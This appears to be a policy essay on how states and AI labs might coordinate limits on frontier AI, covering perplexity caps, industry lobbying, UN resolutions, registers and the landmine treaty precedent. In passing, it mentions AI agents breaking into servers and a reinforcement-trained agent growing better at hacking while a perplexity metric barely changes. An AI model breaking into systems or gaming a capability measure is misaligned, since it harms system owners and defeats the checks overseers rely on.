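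Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and other developers have not stopped. One company's delay does little unless the others match it, which is the usual reason for wanting a common rule.

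OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement between labs rather than states. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores mean better predictions. Perplexity is attractive for a treaty because it measures the model itself. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable models while staying under a compute threshold, but a perplexity limit would still apply to those models.

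Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but he had serious objections to using perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. An agent could then become much better at breaking into computers while its score for predicting text barely changed. Diplomats would be unwise to write perplexity into an annex while the two companies most interested in pacing disagree about it.

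### Do companies that want rules change their governments' minds?

The American evidence is mixed. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that on 12 September Amodei asked companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. In response, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax", singled out Amodei, and pointed to his administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Yet by the end of the month he had signed an accord that included external audits, one of the measures the companies had been discussing.

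The companies may have persuaded Trump, but the summer's break-ins and Australia's complaint could have done so on their own. His shift was also limited to domestic policy, and nothing the executives said in New York appears to have changed the American position on the UN. Industry leaders also disagreed with one another. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown, so Trump could choose the executive he agreed with.

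Chemical companies had more success with the Montreal Protocol. In 1986 the main American industry group for CFCs, and then DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits because they expected restrictions at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. Their support made it easier for the Reagan administration to push for a treaty, but its diplomats and environmental regulators already wanted one. Altman and Amodei would need to win over a hostile president, which the chemical companies did not have to do.

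French experience suggests the opposite. In late 2023, while Mistral, France's most promising developer, was lobbying against strict rules for general-purpose models, France joined Germany and Italy in asking for self-regulation instead. The AI Act kept binding duties, but France had moved towards Mistral's position. A government may find it easier to listen to a national champion that wants fewer rules than to one that wants more.

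European chemical companies suspected in the 1980s that DuPont had substitutes ready and would profit from a ban. AI companies now face similar suspicions. The day after the Council meeting, FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* (2026) asked who would write the rules now that AI executives were at the table with states. Delangue told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few companies and everyone else, and argued for more open-source tools. His company's business is hosting open models, so he also has an interest in the answer.

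How far the suspicion that these rules serve the leading companies is justified depends on the rule. Regular outside audits cost a start-up a much larger share of its revenue than they cost OpenAI, and limits on downloadable weights would hurt the competitors of companies that sell access to closed models. A cap on capabilities would instead hold back the leaders first and give everyone behind them time to catch up. Incident reporting is also hard to explain as self-serving, since the companies with the most advanced agents would probably have the most to report. Drafters can partly address the problem by exempting small developers, as California does, and by letting a public body choose the standard of measurement.

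### What survives an American refusal

A **General Assembly resolution** would best survive opposition from the host states, because no state has a veto there. The Assembly has already overruled the United States on AI once, in February 2026, when it appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Supporters would need to frame the resolution carefully, because most resolutions need a simple majority of those voting, but the UN Charter requires two thirds for recommendations on international peace and security. If all 193 members voted, that would raise the number of votes needed from 97 to 129. Either way, the United States could ignore the resolution without breaking any law.

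A register depends on companies applying, which they can do without Washington's agreement. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call although their government did not, though Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Some large American developers will therefore sign an international text without waiting for the White House. However, Google and Meta did not sign, and a hostile administration could make joining riskier. The Pentagon has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company with federal contracts might decide that being listed on a UN register is not worth another dispute.

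Any group of states could start filing **national reports**, and these would still partly cover American developers. Countries where American developers' agents cause trouble could report it, as Australia could have done in September. The EU's AI Office receives serious-incident reports from American developers too, and it could publish yearly totals without revealing trade secrets. There would still be large gaps. If an American developer's internal agent broke into a server in a country that didn't notice, no member of the scheme would have anything to report.

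A treaty binds only the states that join. If the United States stayed out and the other five host states joined, it would cover nine of the twenty Seoul signatories, or six if China stayed out too. The loss would be greater in computing power, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States and China together had about nine tenths of the capacity in the AI supercomputers it tracked. A future American president could sign, but under the usual procedure two thirds of the senators voting would still have to approve ratification.

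The drafters could at least keep an American refusal from stopping everyone else. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later several of them, including the United States and China, still have not. An AI treaty that required, say, twenty ratifications from any states could take effect much sooner and still allow others to join later.

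Only market rules can compel an unwilling American company to act. A developer that wants European customers has to follow the AI Act, regardless of the US president's views on global governance. If India, Japan and Brazil set the same conditions, leaving all those markets would be very expensive. But a company can withhold a product instead of complying. In 2024 Meta's licence for its new image-reading Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU, after Meta had complained of unpredictable regulation there.

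The American government may retaliate too. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to the EU's digital rules, naming Mistral among them. Smaller economies would find such a threat much harder to withstand than the EU, so they have a strong reason to adopt identical conditions at the same time.

### The landmine treaty

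States have created a regime without the leading powers before. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Supporters negotiated outside the UN's disarmament forums, where any country could block consensus. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a longer transition, and stayed out when the others refused. China and Russia also stayed out. The ban was signed by 122 states in December 1997 and entered into force in 1999.

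The treaty also influenced countries that never joined. Legal trade in these mines almost disappeared, although the United States had stopped exporting them before the treaty. The United States also hardly used them for decades, but it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Recorded casualties fell by roughly two thirds between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

The method would work quite well for AI. A group of willing states could agree on a short text in about a year if they did not have to satisfy the most reluctant government. The 21 countries behind the September call are an obvious core, and a shared standard for incident reports would be useful to them even if nobody else adopted it.

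The results of the landmine ban would carry over much less well to frontier AI. Countries such as Cambodia and Mozambique joined the ban and could then clear the mines in their own soil, so members gained a lot whatever the United States did. Most of the danger to members of an AI treaty would come from models built in states outside it. Landmines were also cheap weapons of limited military value, which made them fairly easy to give up, whereas governments expect AI to determine which economies and armies lead the world.

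Even the landmine ban has weakened where members felt threatened by a country outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the danger from Russia. Finland published its call for control of frontier AI eight months after its withdrawal took effect.
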